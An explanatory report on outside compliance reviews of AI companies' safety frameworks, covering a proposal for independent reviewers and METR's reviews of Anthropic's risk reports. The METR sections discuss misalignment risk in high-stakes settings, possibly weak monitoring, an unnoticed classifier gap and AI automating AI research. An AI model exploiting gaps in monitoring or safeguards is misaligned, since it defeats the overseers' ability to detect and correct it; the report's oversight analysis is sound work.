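OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument is reasonable under the Seoul text, which covers only models that match the most advanced. But OpenAI decided for itself whether the model qualified, and it could use the same argument for any popular model slightly behind its best one.

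### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood and thirteen other researchers propose that companies let independent reviewers in to check whether the companies are following their frameworks. The researchers distinguish this from a review of whether the framework is any good. A company that set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them could still pass a compliance review every year.

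They consider several kinds of reviewer, including accounting, consulting and law firms, security auditors, and organisations such as METR that test models. An accounting firm knows how to audit a procedure but may not be able to tell whether a bioweapons test was well designed, so the researchers suggest combining different kinds of expertise. (One of the fourteen worked at METR, which could gain work from the proposal.)

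The reviewer also has to turn vague promises into specific things to check. One method is to break the framework into controls that the company either has or lacks. As a hypothetical example, a promise to "test regularly" might become a requirement to have a dated test report for every six-month period. This is slower than reading the framework as written, but it leaves less to the reviewer's judgement.

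The researchers set out three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Accounting firm and model evaluators | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and evidence of daily practice |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
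| Response to a breach | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until key areas comply |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be of little use to the public, who would learn only that an accountant had carried out a review. Even the middle version would give outsiders a result they can't get now, although they would have to trust the reviewer about the evidence behind it.

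Companies have some good reasons to hesitate over outside compliance reviews. Reviews cost money and take up managers' and lawyers' time, and small developers may not be able to afford them. Staff may hold back in interviews, and a mistaken pass could give everyone false confidence. Reviewers can also leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. The researchers suggest vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

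Reviews could also help companies trust each other. Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks all include conditions that depend on competitors, and the companies can't apply these sensibly without knowing whether their rivals use the safeguards they describe. Published reviews would provide some of that evidence, and might make it harder for a company to use a competitor's supposed carelessness as an excuse.

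Anthropic and G42 both promised compliance reviews in their frameworks, but no published review of either company has been found. OpenAI has made a narrower promise of outside audits of its security controls.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. METR assessed whether Anthropic's conclusions were sound, not whether the company followed its framework, but the reviews show how much an outsider can learn with more access.

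An early review led to changes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February report about automated research and development, where the concern is that AI could take over much of the work of building better AI. METR then updated its review in anticipation of revisions to the public report.

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, covered February to July. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous use. Whether the gap broke Anthropic's policy depends on what the policy required of those filters at the time. Outsiders had little chance of finding the gap before the company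 did.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

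Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that gives less reassurance as models become more capable. Good evidence that safeguards work would be more likely to apply to the next model too.

The three researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find gaps in its reasoning but could not inspect the underlying records to check its facts. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the researchers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

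Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after receiving its comments. Even when unused, a veto right makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already, though it did not say that they had. This is directly relevant to paragraph II of the Seoul text, under which companies must assess whether their models have breached a threshold.

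The public can't examine most of the evidence behind that judgement. In the accompanying paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least report that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

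METR could publish all of its October review, for which it had seen only one internal document, but much less of what it learned from the wider access described in November.

Anthropic had begun to widen outside evaluators' access before METR's November documents came out. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it had named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and said that evaluators working inside the company could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments. These arrangements seem to be the closest any signatory has come to what Homewood and colleagues propose, though there are still no standards for what such evaluators may see or must report.

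Accenture's independence as Anthropic's evaluator is open to question. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

The same issue will soon arise elsewhere. That month, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.
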